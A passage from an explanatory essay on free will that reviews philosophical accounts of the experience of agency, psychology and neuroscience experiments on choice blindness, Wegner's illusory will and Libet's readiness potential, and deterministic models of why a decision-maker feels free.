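The donor's experience would rule this out only if it presented her as a *fundamental* cause, one whose causing does not consist in anything further. Clarke doubts that it does, because very few people have such a sophisticated idea. He allows that some philosophers who have it might come to experience their actions this way, much as an expert forester may see a pine where other people see only a tree. But then their theory would create the conflict, and everyone else's experience could still be accurate.

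Horgan holds that mental states cause behaviour. On one version of his view, the experience of acting is accurate only if they do. He finds it ironic that philosophers defend mental causation to protect agency, when mental causation can itself seem to threaten the experience of being an agent. Clarke reports that Horgan explains this apparent threat by saying that people experience causation by events as making the effect inevitable, but experience their own actions as up to them. Clarke doubts that people always experience causation this way. For example, a basketball player may experience her throw as causing the ball to fall through the hoop without experiencing the result as inevitable.

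### Alexa's transformation

Nida-Rümelin (2017) proposes that people experience their active behaviour as "brought about by ourselves in a way which excludes" its being causally determined by earlier events, including their own desires and the brain processes underlying them. This is not specific to freedom, since she holds that a squirrel's running also appears this way.

It also doesn't require that the person could have done something else. In one of her examples, a man on a river beach sees a small boy fall into the water and immediately runs to save him. On her view, his values and the situation may have made it impossible for him to do anything else. She would still deny that earlier events causally determined what he did.

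If Nida-Rümelin is right about the experience, rejecting it means saying that people are under an illusion whenever they act or watch others act. To show why this is hard to accept, she describes a drug that makes a friend's smile look like a mechanical change in his face. If the experience of activity is an illusion, the person who took the drug sees the smile as it really is. She thinks only compelling scientific reasons could justify accepting such an illusion, and she is convinced that there are none.

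But this problem arises only if the experience excludes determination by earlier events, rather than just leaving it out. Nida-Rümelin argued that it does in a 2020 exchange with Horgan, which Hu discusses. In her example, Alexa used to experience her actions as everyone else does. Since a strange transformation, she feels her wish for coffee and her belief about how to get it jointly causing her body to move, and she finds this alienating. Nida-Rümelin suggests that if going from experiencing a thing as F to experiencing it as G necessarily involves an impression that the thing itself has changed, then experiencing it as F includes experiencing it as not G. For example, something that looks round and then square seems to have changed, so seeing it as round includes seeing it as not square. Alexa's actions likewise seem to have changed, so she must previously have experienced them as not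 caused by events.

Hu replies to Horgan that people cannot feel the difference between causation by events and causation by things. We can say that a ball broke a window or that the ball's rapid flight caused the window to break, and both describe what we saw. If Hu is right, Alexa's story assumes a kind of experience that may not be possible. This is the strongest anti-reductive reply to Horgan because it gives a reason to think that the gap he relies on does not exist.

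Hu also considers real cases in which mental states cause movements, such as when fear makes someone jump or pain makes them flinch. These feel different from acting, but the difference has simpler explanations. Fear and pain are vivid, while the belief that coffee is in the kitchen hardly feels like anything. People also feel in control when they act and not when they flinch. This sense of control may track how easily they selected the action or how well its results matched their predictions, and events in the brain could produce both the ease and the match.

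Alexa's story also changes two things at once. She becomes aware of inner causes, and she becomes a spectator of her own movements. The second change could explain why she feels alienated. To test Nida-Rümelin's claim, we would have to imagine someone who notices her wish contributing to her movement while still feeling that she is making the movement. She might think that her actions had changed, or she might think that she was noticing more about them, as we do when we look closely at a newspaper photograph and see that its smooth grey is made of dots.

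Even if Nida-Rümelin describes the experience correctly, her 2017 proposal excludes only behaviour that earlier events *determine*. On views like Kane's, reasons cause a choice without determining it, so she would need a further argument that this kind of causation does not count as the person bringing the choice about. She also stops short of agent causation. She earlier said that people experience themselves as causes, but she now thinks this was too quick and claims only that they are actively involved for as long as the movement lasts.

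### Standing apart from one's motives

Hard choices may involve a different experience that seems to count against reductive accounts. Christine Korsgaard wrote in 1996 that a person who deliberates seems to be something beyond all her desires, and to pick which of them to act on. If people really stand apart from all their motives, their choosing can hardly consist in those motives interacting.

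Hu does not recognise this description. He imagines choosing between a doctorate in philosophy and law school. The thought of an absorbing book pulls him towards philosophy, then the memory of a blog post about the job market pulls him away. He never seems to view his attitudes from outside. He also asks how anyone who had stepped back from every attitude could choose, except at random. People can step back from a particular desire, but they may do so by relying on other attitudes. A dieter who resists a chocolate bar, for example, may be relying on her belief that it has more calories than she needs.

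Bayne's examples of self-control are harder for a reductive account. A driver struggling to stay awake seems to be a thing striving against some of her mental states, not a collection of them. This is a good reason to reject the idea that an agent is only a bundle of desires and beliefs, but a reductive account of acting does not require that idea. The driver can be a thing, a whole living organism, and her striving can still consist in events in that organism.

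### Keeping the agent without denying mechanism

Someone can believe that agents are irreducible causes and still accept that mechanism governs what they do. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have defended theories on which agents themselves, as substances, cause their actions, rather than events within them, and earlier factors determine that they will. Pereboom (2015) explores this kind of view in *The phenomenology of agency and deterministic agent causation*. He argues that the experience of acting does not strongly support libertarianism, but that together with other theoretical considerations it does support causation by agents over causation by states.

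He prefers the deterministic version because undetermined agent causes fit badly with physics. Suppose the laws of nature give the physical part of each of many possible actions a probability of 0.32. We should then expect about 32 percent of those actions to occur. If undetermined agents decided each case, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to keep matching that figure. The match would not require a coincidence if deterministic laws governed agent causation too.

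This view keeps the agent as a cause but does not give the donor the kind of freedom libertarians want. Pereboom remains sceptical that we have the free will he thinks moral responsibility requires. It is unclear how much the experience contributes to his case. If Clarke is right that the experience does not present the agent as a fundamental cause, Pereboom's case must rest mostly on the further considerations. The two positions may even be close, since Pereboom also counts it as agent causation when events wholly constitute the agent's causing, as long as the causing does not reduce to those events.

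Nonreductive physicalism preserves agents in a different way. Moore (2023), in *A nonreductive physicalist libertarian free will*, defines it by several claims. On this view, a person's physical properties necessitate her mental ones, so an exact physical copy of the world would contain all the same minds. Every physical effect that has a cause has a complete physical cause. But it also holds that mental properties affect what people do and are distinct from physical ones, partly because different physical states can realise the same mental state, as when hunger takes different physical forms in different species.

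On this view, the donor's decision has both neural properties and the property of being a conscious decision to help the chestnut, and neither replaces the other. The view does not settle whether determinism is true. Moore combines it with undetermined choices, while Christian List uses a related idea to argue that choices can be open to an agent even if physics is deterministic.

Nonreductive physicalists deny that the mind reduces to physics, but they can accept that acting consists in mental states causing behaviour. Moore takes causation by the agent's reasons, motives or character to be necessary for action. Someone who thinks that no events of any kind could amount to her acting will therefore think that such accounts still leave out the agent.

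Nonreductive physicalists also have to explain what mental properties contribute if the physical causes are already complete. Moore takes an example from Fred Dretske in which an opera singer sings "Break!" at a very high pitch and a glass shatters. The pitch breaks the glass, and the meaning of the word contributes nothing. Nonreductive physicalists have to show that the donor's reasons, unlike the meaning of that word, contribute to what happens. Her experience of choosing cannot show this, because she cannot observe whether her finger moved because of what she was thinking or only because of the neural properties that accompanied the thought.

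## How accurately do people report when and why they choose?

The donor cannot observe whether her thoughts about chestnuts moved her finger, but psychologists can sometimes check reports like hers. They design experiments in which they already know something about why a person chose, whether she acted, or when her action began, and then ask her. People have made mistakes about all three, and some scientists have concluded that free will is an illusion. Newer experiments suggest that several of the mistakes are smaller than they first appeared, and the remaining mistakes support a narrower conclusion.

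### Stockings and swapped photographs

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own reasons. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. The pairs were identical, but 12 percent chose the pair on the far left, and the share rose to 17, 31 and 40 percent towards the right. People said they chose for the knit or sheerness of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

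Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no access to the processes behind their choices. They argued that people explain their own choices as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. The result can be confabulation, in which people give a false account of why they did something without realizing they made it up.

The shoppers may have been mistaken only about what caused their impressions. Suppose a woman handles the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest because she felt it last. If she says she chose it for its softness, she correctly reports the impression she acted on and misses only its cause. The experiment also doesn't identify which shoppers were mistaken, since about a quarter would have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had made no difference.

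Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way round this problem in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Many participants explained choices they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, which can't have been the reason for his choice because the woman he had really chosen wasn't wearing any.

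Johansson and Hall called this effect choice blindness, and *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists later demonstrations with consumer products and moral decisions. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional people's reasons were for real and swapped choices. A listener therefore can't easily tell a confabulated reason from a real one. But this doesn't show that people also invent their reasons for ordinary choices, because a fluent speaker might describe both kinds in much the same way.

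### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

These experiments usually count a swap as unnoticed if the participant says nothing about it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether silent participants had missed the swap. In the experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and in 8 of 30 rounds the computer then showed them the one they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise.

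Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 84 percent of the swaps and rarely reported swaps that hadn't happened. Their pupils had also widened, on average, at swaps they hadn't objected to. Ten participants never objected. Nine of these said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. If they knew they were explaining choices they hadn't made, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

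This doesn't fully explain the original result. Grassi and colleagues repeated the test with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces. This time, participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had let pass. Participants probably also found the card trick harder to question than a computer, since anyone who trusted her memory would have had to believe she was holding the wrong photograph moments after choosing it. Some of Johansson and Hall's participants may have been playing along, but others probably confabulated.

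In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with an added step. After some choices, an interviewer helped the participant relive the moment of choosing and describe it in detail before the experimenter handed over a photograph. Participants detected 80 percent of the swaps after these interviews. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through the right kind of attention.

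Better memory could explain at least part of the improvement. Someone who has just described a choice at length is likely to remember the face, and remembering it is enough to spot a swap, whether or not she knows why she preferred it.

### Reporting how much each reason mattered

To test whether people know their reasons, researchers need an independent measure of what influenced them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) derives this measure from people's choices. Participants each made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which the researchers varied so that a computer model could estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. Participants then reported the weights they thought they had used. In another version,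 people chose between films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between reported and estimated weights, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they show no such pattern. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which made their task easy. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

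People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Some weighed all the features, while others used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important one. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method completely correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely from person to person, and people's scores on questionnaires about their own insight did not predict it.

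Participants could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose, as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The participants still did better, even without being paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They evidently knew something that their choices did not reveal, and introspection is the most natural explanation.

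The task made introspection easier than it often is. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later asked about the same nine features that had been on the screen. The shoppers, by contrast, failed to notice an influence that had probably never occurred to them. So these results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's, since people may be good at judging how much a consideration mattered to them but bad at judging whether something they never considered also affected them.

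### Feeling responsible for someone else's movement

A person could be right about her reasons and still be wrong about whether she acted. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer, rather than perceive, that their thoughts cause their actions. In his view, they make this inference when a thought comes just before an action and matches it, and the action has no other obvious cause.

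In 1999, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this idea with 51 undergraduates. Each student sat opposite a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters, and both rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small toys, stopping about every 30 seconds. The student wore headphones that played words such as "swan" and music that signalled when to stop.

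In most rounds, the partner let the student decide where to stop. In four rounds, the partner steered the cursor to a particular toy, and the student heard its name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. The student then rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Shepherd (2015) reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that forced stops averaged 44 when the name came 30 seconds before and 60 when it came five seconds before, compared with 56 for the students' own stops.

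Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people can feel they willed an action that their own thoughts did not cause. They went further and called the experience of conscious will in general an illusion, like believing that a rabbit really popped out of an empty hat.

The evidence is thin for such a large claim. The partner could not always force the stop, so Wegner and Wheatley had only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each delay, and only eight students gave them for all four delays. Reimer adds in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* that the two people were moving the board together throughout. A student might therefore have taken the question to be about how much her own hand had contributed. She could easily misjudge that and still be right that she was acting. The students also rated their own stops close to the middle of the scale, which suggests they were unsure who was responsible even when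 they were free to choose.

Reimer also discusses Wegner's story of playing a video game in a toy shop until he realised that the screen was showing a demonstration. Wegner offered this as a case of thinking he had done something when he had done nothing. But Timothy O'Connor has pointed out that Wegner was moving the joystick and was wrong only about what it did.

A later experiment by Wegner and colleagues avoids some of these problems because the participants kept still. Each faced a mirror while someone hidden behind them put gloved hands where the participant's own would normally appear and made a series of gestures. Participants who heard an instruction for each gesture rated their control over the hands at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing.

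The basic effect seems to be real. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many studies that found similar effects with other tasks. In a study described in *Ageing and agency*, 14 younger adults rated their control over another person's arm movements at an average of 3.36 when the words they heard matched the movements and 1.39 when they did not. The effect was weaker in older adults. But Wegner's average of 3.00 is below the midpoint of his scale, so the instructions made people feel somewhat more in control of the hands without convincing most of them that they were moving the hands themselves.

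Shepherd compares this to vision, which is usually accurate even though experimenters can also fool it in many ways. He favours newer models in which the brain produces the feeling of acting by combining several kinds of information, including intentions, signals to the muscles and what the person sees. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* likewise concludes that Wegner's kind of inference cannot easily explain the feeling by itself. If these models are right, people who move their own hands in good light usually have much better evidence than the students sharing a mouse.

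### Urges produced by an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate an awake patient's brain to learn which tissue to avoid damaging. Michel Desmurget and colleagues did this with seven patients who had brain tumours and reported the results in 2009. When they stimulated parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt they wanted to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, the patients believed they had moved, but the researchers detected no muscle activity. One patient was sure of having spoken and asked what the words had been. When the team stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved without realising it.

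The experience also depends on which part of the brain surgeons stimulate. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts the feeling of "wanting to move" that comes from stimulating the parietal cortex with the uncontrollable urge to make one specific movement that can come from stimulating a motor area nearer the front. If surgeons stimulate the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, patients may feel that something outside them has imposed the movement.

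So people can feel that they have moved when they haven't, and can also move without noticing. But Desmurget and colleagues studied very few people, and *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one patient's tumour was close to the stimulated area and might have changed how the brain was organised there. *Free will debates* adds that nobody tested whether patients could tell an intention produced by stimulation from one of their own. Even if they couldn't, that wouldn't show that ordinary intentions are fake, just as hallucinating an apple doesn't show that real apples are fake.

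### Libet's clock

The most famous argument from neuroscience against free will concerns the moment of decision. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment with five participants, who each took part in at least six sessions. It worked as follows:

1. The participant watched a spot of light go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds.
2. Whenever she felt like it, she flexed her wrist. Libet asked her to let the urge come spontaneously and not to plan the moment in advance.
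3. Afterwards, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.
4. Meanwhile, electrodes on her scalp recorded the electrical activity of her brain, and a sensor on her arm recorded when the muscle became active.
5. The researchers lined up the recordings from 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active, and averaged them. A single recording was too noisy to show the pattern they were looking for.

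The average showed a slow build-up of negative voltage known as the readiness potential. When participants reported no planning, it began about 550 milliseconds before they moved, but they reported first wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. Libet did not reject free will, because he thought people could still consciously stop the movement in the remaining time.

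Nahmias (2002) points out in *When consciousness matters* that Libet's participants had consciously decided before the trials began to flex their wrists at some point, without planning when. That decision, which Libet did not measure, may have been an important cause of every movement.

The readiness potential also does not make a movement inevitable. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, a 2026 article that defends the opposite view, describes the brain activity that came before Libet's participants were aware of their will as "announcing the inevitability of a particular action". But Shepherd cites a study in which Han-Gue Jo and colleagues asked an expert meditator to notice the urge and then wait as long as possible. The readiness potential built up before the urge as usual, yet the meditator waited up to three seconds before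 moving. The signal may therefore reflect an approaching urge, which some people can refuse to act on.

Alfred Mele argues that there is no good reason to date the decision to the start of the readiness potential. If the participants had decided 550 milliseconds before moving, a decision to move at once would take about that long to produce movement. But people watching a similar clock take only about 230 milliseconds to respond to a signal to move. Mele therefore thinks it more likely that the earlier activity leads up to an urge or a decision, and that the decision itself comes later, around the time people report it.

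### How well can anyone time an intention?

Libet relied on his participants to report accurately when they intended to move, but such reports are less reliable than they look. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a tone shortly after each button press. The later the tone came, the later people said they had decided to press. Since the tone came after the press, it can't have changed when they decided. They must have worked out the time partly from what happened after they pressed.

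In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied this question with a man paralysed by a spinal injury. He had an implant with 96 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. When he tried to close his hand, a computer recognised the attempt from his brain activity and stimulated his muscles so that the hand squeezed a ball. The squeeze triggered a tone 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could also close his hand when he had not tried to, or detect an attempt and leave the hand still.

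A man whose intentions a computer could turn into movement used a clock like Libet's to report the timing of his intentions, movements and tones. When everything worked normally, he placed his intention 71 milliseconds before the movement. When the computer did not turn his intention into movement, activity in his motor cortex rose, on average, 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for the start of the intention. This suggests that people place an intention at about the time the motor cortex becomes active, not half a second later. But the researchers estimated that the two times matched only to within about 120 milliseconds, and the result comes from one man with unusual training.

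His reports also contained large errors. He placed both movements and tones about half a second too early, although he judged the gap between them well. He placed his intentions about 200 milliseconds earlier in blocks of trials where the computer left his hand still than in blocks where his hand moved. He may have come to expect his hand to stay still in those blocks, but the difference is further evidence that people don't get the time of an intention directly from their experience.

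This unreliability weakens Libet's conclusion more than it supports it. If people can misplace an intention by a few hundred milliseconds, a gap of 350 milliseconds between the brain signal and the reported intention is not good evidence that the intention came too late. Other researchers have recorded individual neurons in frontal areas that change their activity up to 1.5 seconds before the reported intention, a gap that is harder to explain by errors in reporting. But it is still unclear what that early activity does.

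### A slow build-up from random drift

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the early part of the readiness potential might not be preparation for a particular movement at all. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment and not another, they move when this drift happens to carry the activity across a threshold. In their model, the activity *x* changes in each short time step Δ*t* as follows:

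Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant weak push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the task requires a movement sooner or later. The leak *k* pulls the activity back down as it rises. *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of its effect. Without the random term, the activity would settle at *I/k*. The threshold is higher than that, so the person moves only when the random changes push the activity up to it.

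The model explains why a build-up would appear in the average even if nothing had begun half a second or more before the movement. Suppose someone films a toddler wandering around a garden and keeps only the ten seconds before each time she bumps into the fence. On average, the clips will show her getting steadily closer to the fence, even if she was wandering aimlessly when they began. Libet likewise averaged only stretches of brain activity that ended in a movement, and did not look at similar rises that weren't followed by one.

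*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that, on Schurger's account, the decision to move comes when brain activity crosses a threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. This is close to when people say they first wanted to move. Schurger's team predicted that people would react faster to a sound if their brain activity happened to be close to the threshold. To test this, the team interrupted people with unexpected sounds and asked them to press a button at once. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the fastest responses did follow a slow build-up of activity that began well before the sound. The build-up could not have been preparation to respond to the sound, because people did not expect it.

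In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) looked for a link between the build-up and awareness. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. In about half of the rounds, a tone told the students not to press before they had done so, and they then said whether they had already been preparing to. In the 20 students whose recordings the researchers analysed, the build-up before the tone was no clearer when they said yes than when they said no. The build-up appeared only when they were too close to pressing to stop.

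Some earlier studies found that the build-up accompanied awareness of preparing. Gavenas and colleagues reproduced that pattern by combining rounds in which students failed to stop with rounds in which they stopped and reported preparing. They conclude that the readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention, although people may be able to detect the drift when someone asks them to.

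Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that a different model from Schurger's could produce a similar signal and similar waiting times. In that model, activity rises in a straight line, at a speed that varies from one movement to the next. Libertarians can't use the random term in Schurger's model as evidence for undetermined choices, because scientists use random numbers to represent changes they can't predict in detail, and such changes could still have causes that determine them.

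### Choices that matter

Libet's participants had no reason to flex their wrists at one moment rather than another. Mele compares this to taking one jar of peanuts from a row of identical jars, and doubts that Libet's experiment shows much about choices people make for reasons. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this doubt in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), using choices much like the donor's. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In some rounds, the participant decided which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants had rated the charities beforehand, so the researchers could check whether their choices matched their preferences.

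| | Key press made no difference | Choice decided who got $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 0.99 seconds | 2.33 seconds |
| Match with earlier ratings (0.5 is chance) | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| People with a clear build-up in the last second | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary key presses but no reliable sign of one before the real donations. This fits Schurger's model, because someone who prefers one charity does not need random drift to settle which key she presses.

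In the first analysis of the donations, the evidence that the signal was absent was inconclusive. It became moderate only after Maoz and colleagues measured the signal against a later baseline. A separate analysis of how the voltage changed over the last second, which did not depend on the baseline, supported the signal's absence more strongly. These results make it risky to generalise from Libet's wrist movements to real choices. But because the researchers did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, the results don't show that conscious thought came first in the donations. Other brain activity could still have settled a donation before the person knew what she would do.

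### Predicting a choice and explaining it away

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues looked for such activity with brain scanners while people spontaneously decided whether to add or subtract numbers on a screen. Shepherd reports that they could predict which one a person would choose up to four seconds before the decision, with 59.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

Mark Balaguer, who devised the case of Ralph choosing between Mayberry and New York, argues that such results don't refute even libertarian free will. Libertarians can accept that brain activity comes before a decision and helps to cause it. But they deny that, in choices like Ralph's, earlier events settle which option the person takes. Libet's readiness potential concerned when people moved, not which of two options they chose. A prediction that is right about 60 percent of the time could reflect a slight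 leaning towards adding, which would leave both options open. Balaguer thinks nobody yet knows whether people have libertarian free will, and that to find out, scientists would have to study the moment of choice in far more detail.

This defence could become harder to maintain. Shepherd expects better scanners to make these predictions more accurate, and if researchers could predict nearly every close decision seconds in advance, libertarians could no longer say that the scans detect only slight leanings. Compatibilists would have less to fear because, on their view, if the scanner had detected the person's own reasons for adding, the prediction would not show that she lacked control.

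The experiments on reasons don't establish determinism either. Position made some shoppers more likely to choose the stockings on the right, but most people still chose another pair. An influence that people don't notice can change the odds without fixing anyone's choice. The experiments do weaken people's testimony that nothing else influenced their choice. If the shoppers could sincerely deny an influence that the researchers could measure, the donor's impression that nothing settled her choice is poor evidence that nothing did. The experiments therefore provide an undercutting defeater for her claim. Morris and colleagues' results don't remove it, because their participants judged nine features they had in view, whereas the donor would have to rule out every cause in her brain and her past.

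Wegner made a different claim, that conscious intentions don't cause the actions they precede. Nahmias replies that this can't be established by cases in which a person feels that she acted when she didn't, or acts without feeling that she did. Her conscious intention may still help to cause her action when the two occur together, just as matches cause fires even though some fires start without matches and some matches go out without starting fires.

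Mele adds evidence that conscious planning makes a difference. One study he discusses involved women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the following month. All of those who had also written down when and where they would do it reported doing so, compared with 53 percent of the others. Wegner could answer that unconscious brain processes produced this difference. But Mele does not claim that a conscious plan acts independently of the brain. If the plan has a physical basis in the brain and that basis helps cause the examination, it is hard to see why the planning should count as having no effect.

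Shepherd thinks the experiments on deciding and acting pose no real threat to free will, but he is less confident about unnoticed influences. In one experiment, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the recording ended, 85 percent of those who thought nobody else could hear went to help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person could hear and 31 percent of those who thought a larger group could. Nisbett and Wilson noted that people in such experiments persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them.

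This is also a problem for compatibilists, who usually hold that free agents mostly know what they are doing and why. They could reply that the students were responding to something like a reason, the thought that someone else would probably help, even if they did not recognise it as their reason. That reply is less convincing for influences such as the position of a pair of stockings, which is not a reason to choose that pair. How much freedom such influences take away depends on how often they affect choices people care about, and on whether people could correct for them once they knew about them.

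## Why might a fully determined decision-maker conclude that it is free?

The experiments on choosing show that people can be wrong about when and why they act, but they do not explain why choosing feels open. The calculation with Bayes's rule rested on the assumption that determined reasoning would produce the feeling of freedom as often as undetermined choice would, and Kissel challenged compatibilists to justify that assumption. If we should expect a determined system to report that it is free, we do not need undetermined choice to explain its report.

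In *Dissolving the Question*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives his readers homework: to describe, step by step, a thought process that would give whoever runs it the intuitions behind the free will debate. He rules out arguments about whether people have free will. He also rules out stories about how the belief helped our ancestors, because these might explain why people have the belief but not how their minds produce it.

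### A robot near a cliff

The computer scientist Gary Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, imagines an agent in a computer-generated world, with fruit on one side of it and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything that happens in this world, including what the agent does. Suppose that the agent is a robot that chooses as follows:

1. It lists the moves its motors can make, which are left and right.
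2. It simulates moving left and finds that it would fall off the cliff.
3. It simulates moving right and finds that it would get the fruit.
4. It compares the two results and moves right.

The robot has to treat left as a move it can make until the last step. It can't rule out left on the grounds that it is determined to go right, because it goes right only as a result of comparing the two. Drescher points out that considering the fall ensures that the robot doesn't fall. A fatalist robot that saw no point in choosing would do worse. He adds that a fixed outcome doesn't show that the robot isn't choosing, just as a fixed total doesn't show that a calculator isn't adding.

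John McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, wrote this kind of choice out in logic. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used the example of greedy John, who is in situation S0 and can do A1 or A2:

Result(A1, S0) = S1, in which John has $2 million

Result(A2, S0) = S2, in which John has $1 million

These two lines describe what would follow from each action but leave open which one John will take. A further rule settles that:

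Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) = A1 if John prefers S1 to S2, and A2 otherwise

John always prefers to be richer, so he does A1. The complete theory is deterministic, but its first two lines alone are not. Someone who considers only those lines will find two possible futures. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can introspect the stage at which they have identified their options.

Those lines leave out John's greed. He can do A2 given what they include, but he can't once his preferences and the rule are added, just as David Lewis could speak Finnish only if we ignore that he never learned it. McCarthy also notes that S1 and S2 are simplified situations, not complete states of the world. This suggests an answer to Andrew Sims, who argued that choosing presents several futures as physically possible. If the experience comes from a list like John's, the futures are possible only relative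 to a simplified model that omits John's neurons.

A system could behave the same way without considering any options. One noughts-and-crosses program might simulate its possible moves, while another looks up the right move for each position in a table. McCarthy counts only the first as having even this simple kind of free will. Whether an animal has it therefore depends on what goes on inside the animal, though experiments might help to find out. He suggests one in which an ape uses a lever to drop a prize through six baffles, whose settings decide whether the prize reaches the ape or a rival. If the ape trained on 32 of the 64 possible settings and then succeeded on the other 32 without trial and error, it would probably be working out the consequences of each move.

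### The search as seen from inside

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky traces the feeling of freedom to two conditions. The person doesn't yet know what she will decide, and her planning has labelled each option "primitively reachable", roughly meaning that she could carry it out if she chose to. The feeling can be absent when she is in a jail cell, or when one option is so compelling that she is never uncertain. On this account, the feeling carries real information and can be accurate in a determined world.

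The two conditions, the label and the uncertainty, may not matter equally. Deery and colleagues asked people to choose between a tree charity and a children's cancer charity. Most felt able to choose either, though probably few were in much doubt about which they would choose. In Malcolm Westcott's surveys, people felt least free in close, important decisions, where they should be most uncertain. The label seems to explain the feeling that both options are open better than the uncertainty does. Feeling in control may need a further explanation.

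Yudkowsky also suggests why people think they stand above all their motives. Suppose a woman runs into a burning orphanage to save a child. Afterwards she considers her sympathy for the children and realises that it didn't force her to go in, because she would have stayed out if she had needed to prevent a nuclear war next door. The same is true of every other motive she examines. She concludes that something else, her free will, must have made the decision. Yudkowsky compares this to arguing that because no single neuron controls a choice, all the neurons together don't either.

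The inference is bad, and it could lead someone to reject reductive accounts of agency without having observed an irreducible self. But that doesn't show that her motives together determined her choice. A libertarian like Robert Kane would also expect her to find no decisive motive, because he thinks that in some choices even all the motives together don't determine the outcome.

### A forecast that defeats itself

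A person might fail to foresee her decision because she hasn't finished making it. But some systems can't forecast their own actions correctly however much they know. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a program that forecasts whether the robot will go left or right, and adds a rule that the robot must then do the opposite. If the forecast is "left", the robot goes right, and if the forecast is "right", it goes left. If the program never finishes, there is no forecast. A better program wouldn't help, because the robot would still do the opposite of whatever it forecast.

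The robot is still completely deterministic, and its program's forecasts fail only because of how the robot uses them. A second computer in another room could forecast the robot's move correctly, as long as the robot never received the answer. And if the engineer changed the rule so that the robot always did what its program forecast, every forecast would come true.

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a more general version of this argument, known as diagonalization. He considers every possible decider that answers yes-or-no questions within some time limit, counting silence as a no. Imagine a table of their answers, with one row for each decider and one column for each question. Its first corner might look like this:

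| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| The contrarian | No | Yes | No |

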